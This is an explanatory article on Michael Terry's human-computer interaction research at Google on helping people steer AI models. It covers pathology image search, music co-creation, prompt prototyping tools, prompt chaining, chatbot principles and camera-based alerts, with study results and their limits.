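# Michael Terry's research on helping people steer large language models

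## Michael Terry and the problem of steering a language model

Michael Terry is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field concerned with designing computer interfaces and studying how people use them. People with no training in machine learning now use powerful AI models, and they need ways to tell a model what they want, see roughly how it works and correct it. Terry has worked on this problem at Google. He has done nearly all of this work with others, much of it with his Google colleague Carrie Cai.

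Terry came to Google from the University of Waterloo, where he was an associate professor and founded the HCI Research Lab with Ed Lank. His profile for the 2024 VL/HCC computing symposium, *Michael Terry* (2024), lists him as a research scientist at Google and co-lead of its People + AI Research group (PAIR). PAIR began in 2017, and *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023), by its co-leads, Dixon and Terry, traces it to a belief that AI becomes more useful when its builders consider its users from the start. The group publishes interactive essays and tools for inspecting models, and it contributed to MakerSuite, Google's environment for trying out prompts. Cai manages human-AI interaction research within PAIR and lists Google DeepMind as her employer.

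Google Research's *Michael Terry* page lists publications about a wide range of users, including artists who work with image generators and people who speak through communication devices. In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk, *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry connects this kind of work to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to produce what people intend without harmful side effects.

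### Prompts and Norman's two gulfs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with more text. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to tell it what to do. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to rewrite an angry letter to a landlord in a politer tone. In few-shot prompting, the person adds a few worked examples. The prompt might include three angry letters, each followed by its polite version, and then a fourth letter for the model to rewrite. Neither method changes the model. Getting a new behaviour from a machine-learning system used to require specialists to collect data and train a model on it, but anyone who can write can prompt an LLM.

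Dixon and Terry describe prompt writers as "essentially programming without using a programming language". Prompt writers therefore lack the manual that comes with a programming language. They also lack its error checking. A computer rejects a badly formed line of code, often with a message that points to the error, but an LLM accepts any text and returns a response.

HCI researchers had terms for this sort of trouble long before LLMs. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs that a user has to cross. The Gulf of Execution lies between a person's goal and the controls a system offers. The Gulf of Evaluation lies between what the system then does and the person's understanding of it. For example, a guest in a rented flat wants the living room warm by evening. The guest faces the Gulf of Execution when trying to work out which thermostat button, "mode", "hold"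 or "prog", will make the room warmer later. The guest presses one, the display shows "21", and the radiator stays cold. The guest now faces the Gulf of Evaluation, because the heating may be slow to start, 21 may be the present temperature, or the guest may have set the schedule for Sunday.

Studies by Terry, Cai and their colleagues suggest that the first gulf is wider with an LLM than it looks. It seems almost closed because people control the model with ordinary language.

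### Control before prompts: tissue images and four-part harmony

Two of the group's earlier studies used models other than language models. In both, the output was reasonable by a technical standard but wrong for the person who had asked for it.

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe SMILY, a search tool they built for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from samples of tissue and fluid. A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy gives SMILY an image of it and gets back similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers that serve as coordinates, and SMILY returns the images whose coordinates are closest to the query's.

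What counts as "similar" depends on what the doctor wants to know at that moment, so a more accurate network would not solve the problem. Three pathologists who worked with the team over several months, for example, wanted the search to focus on one particular gland, or to ignore inflammation that might matter to them at another time.

So the team added three controls, all of which leave the network as it is. Doctors can crop the image and search on the cropped region alone. They can mark a few good results, and SMILY averages the embeddings of those results and searches again from the average. Or they can move sliders for medical concepts, such as the degree to which glands have fused together. To make the sliders, two pathologists labelled the concepts they saw in 100 images. For each concept the team then fitted a simple classifier that divides the embeddings of images showing the concept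 from those of other images. The direction at right angles to the dividing surface, $V$, points towards "more of this concept". If $q$ is the embedding of the query, a slider setting of +0.5 produces a new query

$$q' = q + 0.5\,V$$

and SMILY returns the nearest neighbours of $q'$. About 20 labelled images were enough to get close to the direction that the full set of labels gave.

The sliders worked as intended. Pathologists who did not know which results came from a slider rated the presence of the wanted concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. But doctors who asked for less gland fusion expected to see separate glands and sometimes got tissue with no glands, until the team retrained the slider using examples of the opposite concept.

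In a separate user study, twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier diagnoses had conflicted. They used SMILY for three images and an ordinary ranked grid of results for the other three. They rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and the effort as lower (2.8 against 3.3). All twelve preferred SMILY. They also trusted it more, with the largest difference in benevolence, roughly whether the system seems to act in the user's interest (5.8 against 2.6).

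The result is mixed, because trust increased but it is unknown whether the doctors diagnosed any better. The abstract reports no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but that rests on finding no significant difference among twelve people, and Cai and colleagues accept that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial. They also note the risk of confirmation bias, since a doctor who steers the search towards a hunch may take the results as support for it. One participant had the same worry and asked how much of the response was just "my subjective interpretation".

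The pathologists also used the controls to investigate strange results. When SMILY returned one, they could not tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake or detected a feature they had missed. Some of them cropped out whatever they suspected of misleading the search and ran it again to see if the strange results went away. The team had designed the tools to help people express what they wanted (the Gulf of Execution), but the doctors also used them to understand what the system had done (the Gulf of Evaluation).

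*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (2020), by Louie, Coenen and colleagues including Cai and Terry, took up the same question with amateurs. It used Coconet, a model that fills in missing notes in short passages of four-part harmony. The study defines novices as people who have played an instrument but have little or no formal experience of composing. Eleven of them first tried a conventional interface, in which the user draws some notes and the model completes the rest. The four voices arrived at once, so people who could hear that something was off could not find the note responsible. One participant wrote a dark, suspenseful motif and got back what sounded like music for "an upscale restaurant". The harmony was correct, but users had no way to tell the model what was wrong with the music, so they could only generate another version and hope it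 was better.

The team's answer was Cococo, an editor with controls around the same model. Users choose which voice and which stretch of time the model should fill. They can ask for several versions and listen to each, and they have sliders for happier or sadder, more conventional or more surprising, and closer to or further from a chosen example. Most of the sliders work by what the team calls a soft prior. At each time step Coconet assigns a probability to each of 46 pitches, and Cococo multiplies these by a second set of probabilities that favours what the user asked for:

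$$p_{\text{adjusted}} \propto p_{\text{coconet}} \times p_{\text{softprior}}$$

For "sadder", the second set favours the notes of whichever minor chord Coconet already gives the highest probability at that moment. It never gives any note a value of zero, so a pitch outside that chord can still be chosen if it fits the surrounding music very well. As with SMILY, the model needs no retraining.

Twenty-one novices each wrote one piece with Cococo and one with the conventional interface, with 15 minutes per piece. On seven-point scales, they rated Cococo as more controllable (5.9 against 3.5) and more comprehensible (5.3 against 3.2), and they felt more strongly that the piece was their own (5.2 against 3.8). Their ratings of effort and of the music's uniqueness did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. All these ratings came from the composers, not listeners. Like the SMILY study,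 this one compared having a whole set of controls with having none of them, so it cannot show how much any single control contributed.

Cococo had no control for speed or the number of notes in a passage. People who wanted a busier passage pushed the slider towards "surprising", which sometimes helped because busyness and surprise are loosely correlated. Others used roughly the same approach as few-shot prompting. They drew the kind of pattern they wanted in the first half of a voice and hoped the model would continue in the same way.

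### GenLine and the unwritten syntax

Sliders only work if a designer has anticipated what people will want to change. A language model appears to lift that restriction, because a user can ask for anything that fits into a sentence. Jiang and colleagues, again including Cai and Terry, studied what happens when people try this in *Discovering the Syntax and Strategies of Natural Language Programming with Generative Language Models* (2022). Their tool, GenLine, turns plain-language requests into code. A programmer opens a small dialog at the cursor and types a request, and an LLM writes the code using prompts that the team prepared for particular coding tasks.

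Fourteen participants had a week to complete two website-building tasks with GenLine. They recorded their screens, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Most requests were about the size of one line of code, though some described a broad goal and left the rest to the model. Less experienced programmers wrote mainly in plain English, while experts tended to mix in fragments of code. People found the tool handy for routine code and for looking up commands quickly, and the experience could seem "magical" at its best.

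When the output was wrong, participants reworded their requests, asking for less at a time or swapping one word for another. The study found no tactic that worked better than the rest. Participants came to feel that they had to learn the model's "syntax", even though natural language was supposed to spare them that. A programming language has written rules, but GenLine's users had to infer theirs from which phrasings worked. They learned very little from a failure, because an ambiguous request, an unlucky wording or a task beyond the model could each produce code that did the wrong thing.

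Papers in this line of work often present their tools as help for "non-experts" or "novices". The participants in these studies were not experts in machine learning, but some had expertise in other fields. The pathologists had between one and 20 years of practice after residency. Louie and colleagues found their composers, who included engineers and designers, through mailing lists at their own institution. GenLine's users were building websites, and some were expert programmers. If people this comfortable with software struggled to get a model to do what they meant, others would probably struggle at least as much, but these studies did not test that.

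The LLMs of 2022 were also far weaker than today's, so finding the right phrasing may take less effort now. But wording a request well still seems to be a skill that people have to learn. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks* (2026), students who wrote prompts to produce code reported that the work taught them to write specific prompts and to put difficult concepts into plain language. They still tended to agree that solving a problem by describing it was easier than writing the code.

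Typing a request to a language model and repairing one are different tasks. A pathologist who had pushed one of SMILY's sliders too far remarked, "Let's see if I can back off a little", and knew which way to move it. Someone whose request has produced the wrong code can always write another, but there is no equivalent direction to move in, so they have very little to go on in deciding what the new request should say.

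## Building with prompts: quick prototypes and chains of smaller steps

A prompt that works only some of the time is too unreliable for a product, but it can be good enough for a designer who wants to know whether an idea is worth pursuing. Designers make prototypes, rough versions of a product, to try an idea before anyone spends much on it. For a long time this was hard to do with AI features. Designers could draw an app's screens, but they had to fake the AI, for instance by writing imaginary conversations or asking a colleague to play its part.

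In prompt-based prototyping, the designer writes a prompt for an existing LLM and tries the feature right away. In a 2023 talk for UCSD Design Lab's *Designing Human-AI Systems for Creativity and Beyond*, Terry compared this to paper prototyping, in which people sketch an interface by hand and change it on the spot.

### PromptMaker and the three-week sprint

Jiang, Olson and colleagues, including Terry and Cai, studied eleven people at Google who had built prototypes or features with prompts (*PromptMaker*, 2022). Eight, mostly designers, took part in a three-week sprint in August 2021. The other three were front-end engineers who had spent several months building prompt-based features for creative writers, and they attended a one-hour workshop. The sprint participants used a tool, also called PromptMaker, where they could write a prompt as free text or fill in rows of examples, then test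 it on different inputs. They built eight prototypes, including one that wrote reading-comprehension questions about a paragraph and one that wrote a podcast introduction for any celebrity the user named.

Participants felt they worked much faster. One guessed "maybe four times as fast", and another had sketched an idea in 20 minutes without first writing a long document to explain it. They saved much of this time by not having to wait for other people. Designers used to have to find machine-learning specialists, ask them what was possible and persuade them to build something. Now they could test an idea themselves and bring engineers a working example.

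They also learned by trial and error what the model could do. One participant tried to build a classifier for scientific methods, which was unreliable, and then a generator of word definitions, which seemed too easy for the model. A third prompt, which invented characters for a game, was closer to the limit of the model's ability.

Like GenLine's users, participants had trouble finding the right wording. A prompt beginning "The sentence that uses the word" produced good example sentences, while a plain request to use the word in a sentence did not. The model had learned to continue text, so participants had to work backwards from the result they wanted to text that would naturally lead to it. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024) describes a similar approach among software teams, some of which started with sample content and then wrote a prompt to produce it.

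Besides wording their prompts, participants in the PromptMaker study struggled to come up with examples and evaluate results. Few-shot prompts need examples, and most participants invented their own until they ran out of ideas. One person supplied tourist descriptions of Seattle, hoping for descriptions of other cities, and could not stop the model from writing about Seattle. The same prompt could also give a different result on each run, so people could not tell whether an edit had helped or they had just been lucky. To find out, they had to read a lot of output, which they mostly judged by eye. Several wanted a fixed set of test inputs or a score they could track across versions.

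Jiang and colleagues also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a prototype. A failed prompt does not show that an idea is impossible, because a better prompt or a specially trained model might work. A prompt that succeeds on a few inputs may also fail when real users try it.

### Mock-ups, phones and MakerSuite

Sprint participants wanted to put their prompts inside the programs they already used to design screens. *PromptInfuser* (Petridis, Terry and Cai, 2023) describes a plugin that does this for Figma, a popular interface-design program. A designer links text boxes in a mock-up to a prompt, so that pressing a button runs the model and fills in the results. Fourteen professional designers each made one mock-up with the plugin and another with Figma and a separate prompt editor, and 13 preferred the plugin. They rated it 6.2 out of 7 for communicating a product idea, against 4.6 for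 the separate tools. Seeing the output in the layout also made faults harder to overlook. One designer's recipe prompt was supposed to suggest two dishes but often gave three or four. The designer said that in a text editor they would have copied the good ones and ignored the rest. Some designers found it tiring to switch between the prompt and the layout, and Petridis, Terry and Cai warn that a design built around one model's faults may soon be out of date.

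Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In Situ AI Prototyping*, extended the idea beyond the office with MobileMaker, which runs prototypes on phones. Sixteen testers tried one prototype on a phone and another on a desktop computer, and rated the phone experience as more authentic (5.9 against 3.3 out of 7). One tester photographed a carton of milk, expecting a playlist for a coffee shop, but got songs with titles such as "Cream". Nobody had decided whether the music should suit the object or the mood of the scene.

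Testers could also describe a change in ordinary language and try the revised prototype within moments. They enjoyed this, but it evidently narrowed what they thought of requesting. They tended to suggest things that MobileMaker could do, such as adding a drop-down menu. More ambitious ideas, such as building the feature into a social media platform, came up more often with the ordinary Figma mock-up.

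PromptMaker contributed to a public product, MakerSuite. Huffman and Woodward (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, announced it in March 2023 as a prototyping tool for selected developers, and Cai dates its launch to Google's developer conference that May. Google later dropped the waiting list and opened the tool to people in 179 countries, according to its *Make with MakerSuite*. Dixon and Terry say MakerSuite builds on the PromptMaker research and cuts prototyping time "from months to minutes". That claim goes well beyond the PromptMaker study, which relied on eleven people's recollections and did not measure how long prototyping took.

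Google dropped the MakerSuite name in December 2023, when it introduced Google AI Studio. ETCentric's *Google Debuts Turnkey Gemini AI Studio for Developing Apps* (2023) called the new tool essentially a revamped MakerSuite. *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Gokturk and Banks, 2023) presents it as a free web tool in which developers write prompts and then get a key to use the model in their own apps. Within months, the MobileMaker team was using it as the conventional tool in its desktop comparison.

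The method spread well beyond Google. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that prompt-based prototyping had become a dominant way of using LLMs in interface design.

### How AI Chains divides a task

Some people in the PromptMaker sprint wanted a prototype to follow a set procedure, such as the usual steps of booking a restaurant table, but could not find a way to write this into a prompt. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) offers a way to do this by splitting a task into a chain of steps. Each step has its own prompt and its own run of the model, and its output is fed into the next step. Crowdsourcing projects had long divided large jobs among many online workers in a similar way.

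The method targets three weaknesses of the LLMs of the time. They were bad at problems that require several steps of reasoning. Their output also got worse over long stretches of text, because a model bases each word partly on the words it has already produced, so errors build up and the text becomes repetitive. Researchers call this exposure bias. Finally, small changes in the wording or layout of a prompt could change the result a great deal. Giving the model a short, narrow task limits each of these problems.

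Wu and colleagues looked through 73 existing demonstrations of LLMs to find out which narrow tasks a model could handle in one run. They settled on eight basic operations, though they do not claim the list is complete.

| Operation | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category | Decide whether a question has an answer |
| Factual query | Supplies a fact | Give the population of a US state |
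| Generation | Writes something new | Write a very short horror story about breakfast |
| Ideation | Lists ideas or examples | Suggest ways to improve a crowded slide |
| Information extraction | Picks out details from a text | Find the airport codes for a planned trip |
| Rewriting | Changes the form of a text | Turn a first-person sentence into the third person |
| Split points | Divides one text into several items | Turn a paragraph of feedback into a list of problems |
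| Compose points | Merges several items into one text | Turn a list of problems and suggestions into a review |

Classification is useful as a check before the rest of a chain runs, or for sending different inputs down different paths. Factual queries, generation and ideation add new material a little at a time, which helps with exposure bias. The remaining four operations rearrange text into a form the model can use more easily.

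In the paper's main example, a user starts with feedback that Alex, when presenting, puts too much text on the slides, wanders between topics and does not engage the audience. The user wants to turn this into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When Wu and colleagues asked for this in a single prompt, the model returned a rather impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete advice on all three problems.

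Their chain has three steps. The first splits the feedback into a list of three problems. The second asks the model for suggestions on each problem in a separate run, so the suggestions for one problem cannot influence those for another. For "too much text", the model might suggest "use more graphics". The last step gives the model the problems and suggestions and asks for one friendly paragraph. The result covers all three problems and sounds more constructive, although the same model was used throughout.

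The user can intervene at three levels. The smallest change is to the prompt for one step, for example asking for shorter suggestions. The user can also edit what one step passes to the next. If the model suggests that Alex "read outlines", the user can replace this with advice to emphasise the main points, and the final paragraph will draw on the new version. Finally, the user can change the chain itself by adding, removing or reconnecting steps on a flow chart.

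### Testing chains with 20 people

Wu and colleagues compared this interface with a plain text box modelled on the standard way of trying out GPT-3, then OpenAI's model. Both interfaces ran on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Twenty employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists, each did one task twice, once with each interface. Half worked on the review for Alex. The rest made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris, using a chain that listed situations a traveller might meet, wrote English sentences for each and translated them.

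Participants felt more in control with the chain, rating it 6.2 out of 7 against 4.5 for the text box. The gap was larger for how well the system helped them think through the task (6.0 against 3.6). With the text box, an average of 51% of their runs repeated the previous one unchanged, in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When they made edits, participants using the chain mostly refined what the model had written, while those using the text box more often threw the output away or wrote their own.

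Two raters then compared each person's two results without knowing which interface had produced each one. One preferred the chained result 85% of the time and the other 80%. People took 14.6 minutes on average with the chain and 12.4 with the text box. That difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 people in the study, a modest slowdown could easily go undetected.

Nine participants found the chains clear and informative, but also more complex and harder to learn. Four were unsure how a change in one step would affect the final result. Three said they would rather use the text box to try out odd ideas. The freedom of the text box also led five people to wander off task. One of them saw the flashcard sentence "That man is suspicious to me" and tried to get the model to tell the rest of the story.

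### How much came from the researchers' steps

Wu and colleagues supplied a good chain for each task, so participants may have done better partly because an expert had already worked out how to divide the problem. The text box also came with ready-made prompts, so the comparison was not entirely one-sided. But the flashcard task suggests that the chain gave people an idea of how to approach the work, as well as an interface. Four of the ten people who made flashcards used the text box only to translate English sentences they had thought up themselves, although one of the supplied prompts showed how the model could write them. One of the four admitted that their cards lacked variety, a problem that one step of the chain addressed.

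Another example in the paper tests the steps without the interface. The researchers built a chain to repair code for charts that broke a rule of good design, and tested it on five faulty charts with no user steering it. The chain identified the broken rule in all five cases and proposed a useful repair in two. A single prompt, tried in several versions, explained at most one case correctly. Five charts judged by one author is weak evidence, but it suggests that well-chosen steps can improve the output on their own.

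The steps alone probably do not explain why people felt more in control. One participant tried to rebuild the review chain inside the text box. The problems and suggestions piled up in one long prompt, and the participant became "very nervous to edit anything" in case it affected the rest. This person knew the steps but couldn't keep them separate in the text box. To measure the effects of the steps and the interface separately, a study would need a third group who worked in the text box with the researchers' steps as written instructions. The choice of steps probably explains much of the improvement in results, but the sense of control probably comes more from being able to see and edit the steps separately.

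At the end of their sessions, participants could alter the chains. Fifteen of the 20 suggested at least one change and 11 got one working, though improving a good chain is easier than inventing one. One change added a check on whether Alex could act on each suggestion.

### When people build their own chains

In *PromptChainer* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Terry and Cai, studied people building chains from scratch. PromptChainer is a visual editor in which each step appears as a box and lines show where its output goes. Three designers and a developer each brought a task they thought needed several runs of a model, along with draft prompts for each step. All four built what they had planned in an hour-long session, with chains averaging between five and six boxes. Their projects included a music chatbot, a writing assistant and a generator of product descriptions.

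Participants also split tasks for reasons other than the model's limits. One who wanted ideas for summer activities could have asked for them directly, but instead built a general idea generator followed by a filter for summer, so that they could swap in a different filter later. The participant with the writing assistant had the model draft three story outlines, because the one it ranked highest was often not the one he liked best.

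The same writer ran into a problem with running steps separately. His chain wrote a paragraph for each point in the outline and then joined the paragraphs together. At the start of the story, a character named Morris hated eating flies, but the last line implied he loved them, because the last paragraph was generated without access to the earlier ones. Separate runs were an advantage in the review for Alex, where the three criticisms had little to do with each other, but the parts of a story have to be consistent.

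Chains can also break when one step passes its result to the next. In the team's earlier trials with engineers and designers, a small edit to a prompt could turn a short phrase into a numbered list, which the next step could not process. A poor early result could also spoil everything after it. PromptChainer therefore lets users test a step by itself, or pause the chain and correct a result before it reaches the next step. The writer, for example, added "The End" to his outline so that the story would close with those words, but the next step expanded them into a paragraph that repeated them over and over. He noticed the problem quickly but needed some help from the researcher to fix it.

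The study had four participants and did not compare their chains with single prompts, so it does not establish whether chains made by ordinary users produce better results. The participants had also prepared in advance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have picked tasks that were easy to divide. The sessions do show that people who had written few prompts, or had only seen demonstrations, could assemble a working chain with some support.

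### Agents that plan their own steps

In 2022 a person had to decide on the steps. An AI agent, a system in which an LLM works towards a goal over many actions, now drafts its own plan, carries it out and changes it as results come in. *AI Chains* had already suggested that a model could help users work out the sub-tasks. Current models can also reason through several steps and write long texts without repeating themselves. A single prompt is now enough for Alex's review, so there is much less reason to build a fixed chain to make up for a weak model. Unlike a fixed chain, an agent can also add a step that nobody foresaw. Fixed chains still suit work that has to follow the same procedure every time, such as sorting incoming complaints, where someone may later need to check what happened at each stage.

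Other benefits of chains never depended on the model being weak. One of the faulty charts used the size of its circles to show which region a car came from, and size is a poor way to show categories. The user could use colour instead, leave the region out or use size for a different measurement, depending on what they wanted the chart to show. Similarly, a more capable model might have written better outlines for the writer who chose between three, but he would still have had his own favourite. In both cases it helps to see an intermediate result and change it before the work continues. An agent gives users that chance if it shows its plan and accepts corrections instead of presenting only its finished work. Terry and his co-authors later called this kind of agreement about how an AI should do a task "process alignment".

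Steps are harder to keep visible when there are many of them. The music chatbot built in PromptChainer used a chain small enough to fit on one screen, but it was still unclear which intermediate results belonged to which of the original questions. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single job, and few users would read them all. Its designers have to decide which steps users should see and when a correction would still make a difference.

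## Turning feedback, criteria and plans into instructions

People often steer a chatbot by reacting to what it has just written. They complain that a reply is too long, or that it should have asked a question first, and the chatbot usually does better for the rest of the conversation. But with the chatbots of 2023, the next conversation started without the correction. To make it last, users had to turn it into an instruction in the prompt.

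In *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, including Cai and Terry, studied why it is hard to turn feedback into instructions. They asked eight software engineers and designers to write principles, or rules for how a chatbot should behave, for chatbots of their choice. Participants had to work out what they disliked about a reply, then find a rule that would prevent it. Rules worked better when they stated what should happen and when. For example, if a chatbot had not introduced itself, it was better to tell it to do so at the start and explain what it could help with. When a reply was merely passable, participants struggled to imagine a better one.

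They wrote 79 principles. Some always applied, such as "Act grumpy all the time". Others depended on a condition, such as recommending a different cuisine if the user mentions what they ate the night before. A few took several turns to carry out. Under one of these, the host of a role-playing game had to put small obstacles in the player's way and not let them succeed at the first attempt. A list like this works rather like a program with conditions and branches, although its author sees only sentences.

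### From a reaction to a rule

ConstitutionMaker shows three candidate replies at each turn. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite one. For praise and criticism, an LLM suggests three possible reasons, and the user picks one or types their own. Given a second prompt, the LLM turns the reason into a principle, using the conversation so far to work out when the principle should apply. If the user rewrites a reply, the model first describes how the two versions differ and then proposes a principle. The user can edit the principle and rewind the conversation to see whether the chatbot behaves differently.

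One participant was testing FoodBot, a meal-planning chatbot, and asked which restaurant on a list had the best thin-crust pizza. FoodBot named only Pizzaiolo. The participant disliked the reply but could not explain why. When he chose to criticise it, the tool suggested several reasons, including that the reply left out the other pizzerias. The tool turned this reason into a principle that when a user asks about a quality of the items on a list, FoodBot should cover every item that has it. The new replies compared the crusts at each restaurant. The participant said the suggestions had given him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike. That is useful, but he may have accepted a plausible reason instead of finding his own.

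ConstitutionMaker does not change the model. For each reply, it sends the model a description of the chatbot, the list of principles and the conversation so far. A user can therefore delete a principle before the next reply, but replies may also fail to reflect a principle, like anything else in a long prompt. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, uses principles to train the model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and developers then train it on the results. Those principles affect everyone who uses the model, and deleting one from the list after training does not undo its effect.

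### Fourteen people and two chatbots

Petridis and colleagues compared the tool with a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and left users to write their own principles. Fourteen professionals who had written at least a few prompts spent 20 minutes with each version, working on FoodBot and a holiday planner called VacationBot. They then rated both versions on seven-point scales. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions did not really differ.

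| What participants rated | ConstitutionMaker | Writing their own | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules could guide the chatbot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 | .007 |
| Easy to turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
| Quick and efficient to write rules | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| Hard mental work | 3.00 | 5.21 | .002 |

All four differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants' ratings of how varied their principles were did not differ significantly (p = .06). Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker, and they wrote more principles with it, 6.8 per chatbot compared with 4.4 (p < .001).

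These results show that people found the work easier and felt more effective, but not that the chatbots got better, because no independent raters compared the replies. A longer list of rules is not necessarily an improvement either. Of the 95 principles people wrote with the full tool, 40 came from praise, and for 37 of those the participant picked a ready-made reason. With criticism, participants typed their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. They seem to have had clearer ideas about what they disliked, while ready-made reasons for praise were easy to accept.

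Still, by praising replies, participants could find rules they would have missed by criticising them. One participant, who had earlier mentioned her two young children, asked VacationBot for hikes. It gave three replies but noted in only one that the hikes suited young children. She praised that reply, which produced a rule about using what the traveller had already said. If she had seen only a single reply, she might not have noticed that anything was missing.

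### When rules clash or fade

Some rules were too vague to change anything, such as one telling FoodBot to be "cognizant" of dietary preferences. The person who wrote it wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. ConstitutionMaker sometimes produced rules that were too specific. One participant liked that VacationBot asked questions before suggesting a destination, and praised it for asking about budget. The resulting rule told VacationBot to ask about budget first, and from then on the chatbot asked only about budget.

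Principles could also contradict each other. A participant using the simpler version wanted more hotels to choose from, so he told VacationBot to give at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted it to pick a restaurant and told it to give only one. VacationBot alternated between the two. Neither version of the tool could detect conflicts or rank one principle above another. Petridis and colleagues suggest having an LLM check pairs of principles for conflicts. Here, the participant could probably have fixed the problem by telling VacationBot to give at least ten recommendations when the user wants options and one when the user wants a decision.

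They also warn that a model may "forget" older principles as the list grows. They propose using the principles to create training data, which would bring the method closer to Constitutional AI. Training might make the model follow the principles more reliably, but it would not clarify how many hotels the participant wanted.

Choosing the better of two replies would be quicker than explaining a preference, but the choice doesn't show the reason for it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one politely asks what the words mean. A person who compared them preferred the second and wrote that the first sounded "a little snarky". Without that explanation, an LLM might guess that people like detail.

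Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, turns many such explanations into candidate principles, groups similar ones and keeps those that best predict people's choices. It then adds principles from a survey about how AI should behave in general. Of 51 people who compared the result with a list inferred from preferences alone, 41 preferred the new list for their own use. The survey may explain much of this preference. Every answer that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and people raised those subjects far more often in the survey than when explaining a choice between two replies, so the comparison cannot show how much the written reasons helped.

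### Gensors and one question at a time

ConstitutionMaker puts all its principles into one prompt, so changing one can affect how the model applies the others. Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025), again including Cai and Terry, kept each requirement separate in *Gensors*, a system that lets people create camera-based alerts by describing what they want to know about. It uses a multimodal LLM, which accepts images as well as text.

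The team first gave six designers a plain prompt box. The designers thought of 47 uses, from a warning about a burning pork chop to a record of time spent practising Korean. As they added conditions, their prompts became unwieldy and the model no longer checked every condition. One designer wanted to know when his living room was messy, but the model kept counting a throw blanket with a pizza design as part of the mess.

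Gensors divides the task into criteria, each a short question such as whether the room has any uncovered electrical outlets. The model answers each question in a separate run, as in AI Chains, but the runs happen in parallel, every three seconds by default. A green or red label shows each answer, with a short explanation. A second model combines the answers into a verdict, or the user can set a simple rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass. Users can switch off all but one criterion, move things around in front of the camera and see whether the answer changes. They can also add photographs to explain what they mean.

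Twelve people from the researchers' institution tried Gensors and a single-prompt version at home, with 25 minutes for each. They built one alert for a cluttered desk and another for dangers to a toddler. On seven-point scales, they rated Gensors higher for control (6.3 against 4.5), for understanding what the model could detect (6.1 against 4.2) and for communicating their requirements (6.4 against 4.2). Their ratings of how well they could test their alerts did not differ significantly (6.3 against 5.0).

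One participant using the single prompt wanted an empty can to count as clutter. He suspected that an "and" in his prompt was the problem, but changing it to "or" worked only some of the time. He had to find out whether "it's my wording or the model misfiring", the same uncertainty that GenLine's users had faced. Another participant, using Gensors, switched off every criterion except the one that counted objects. Gensors counted at least eight on his desk but still did not classify the desk as cluttered, so he specified that more than four was clutter. He could see which judgement was wrong and change only that one.

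Gensors also suggests criteria, which helped people see what they had missed. Many had not considered uncovered outlets when listing dangers to a toddler. For the desk, it suggested checking for a usable area free of objects, which some participants found a surprising way to think about mess. It also proposed tests, such as partly hiding a coin behind a larger object to see whether the model still detected a choking hazard.

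One participant worried that the suggestions were "too easy to say yes to" and might stop people from thinking about their own preferences. Some suggestions were also wrong. When one user supplied pictures of safe and unsafe scenes, the model wrongly inferred that there was a toilet in her bedroom and suggested checking that its lid was closed. Separate criteria may also miss dangers that arise only in combination. A stool is harmless by itself, but one beside a high shelf can put medicine within reach, and someone has to think of asking about that combination.

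Liu and colleagues did not count the hazards the finished alerts missed or the false alarms they raised. For a toddler alarm, those numbers matter more than the builder's sense of control. The participants were comfortable with technology and had to imagine being new parents, and some felt they knew little about the subject.

### A colleague gets a compass, an AI gets tracks

A toddler alarm responds within seconds, so its owner can adjust it and try again. An agent that works for hours gives people far fewer chances to make adjustments, so they may try to anticipate every problem in writing before it starts. The resulting specification, which describes the outcome a person wants, can run to several pages.

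For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues, including Cai and Terry, asked 16 professionals to each choose a project that would take a few months and write two specifications for it, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI. The projects included designing a musical instrument controlled by gestures and reviewing research on disability. Participants had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied. The researchers described the AI as competent, able to search the internet and run code, and powered by the latest models, which at the time included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

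The versions written for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for colleagues averaged 175. The versions for colleagues mostly worked as a "compass", giving a direction and leaving the route open, while those for the AI laid down "railway tracks". All 16 participants specified particular outputs for the AI, and half named sources it should use. Many also set rules for when it should stop and check in. One participant, who was planning to renovate a house in San Francisco, explained the goal to a human helper in two paragraphs without saying where to look, because "I hired them because they know where to go". For the AI, he kept those paragraphs and added a list of places to look, including the city's building and planning departments.

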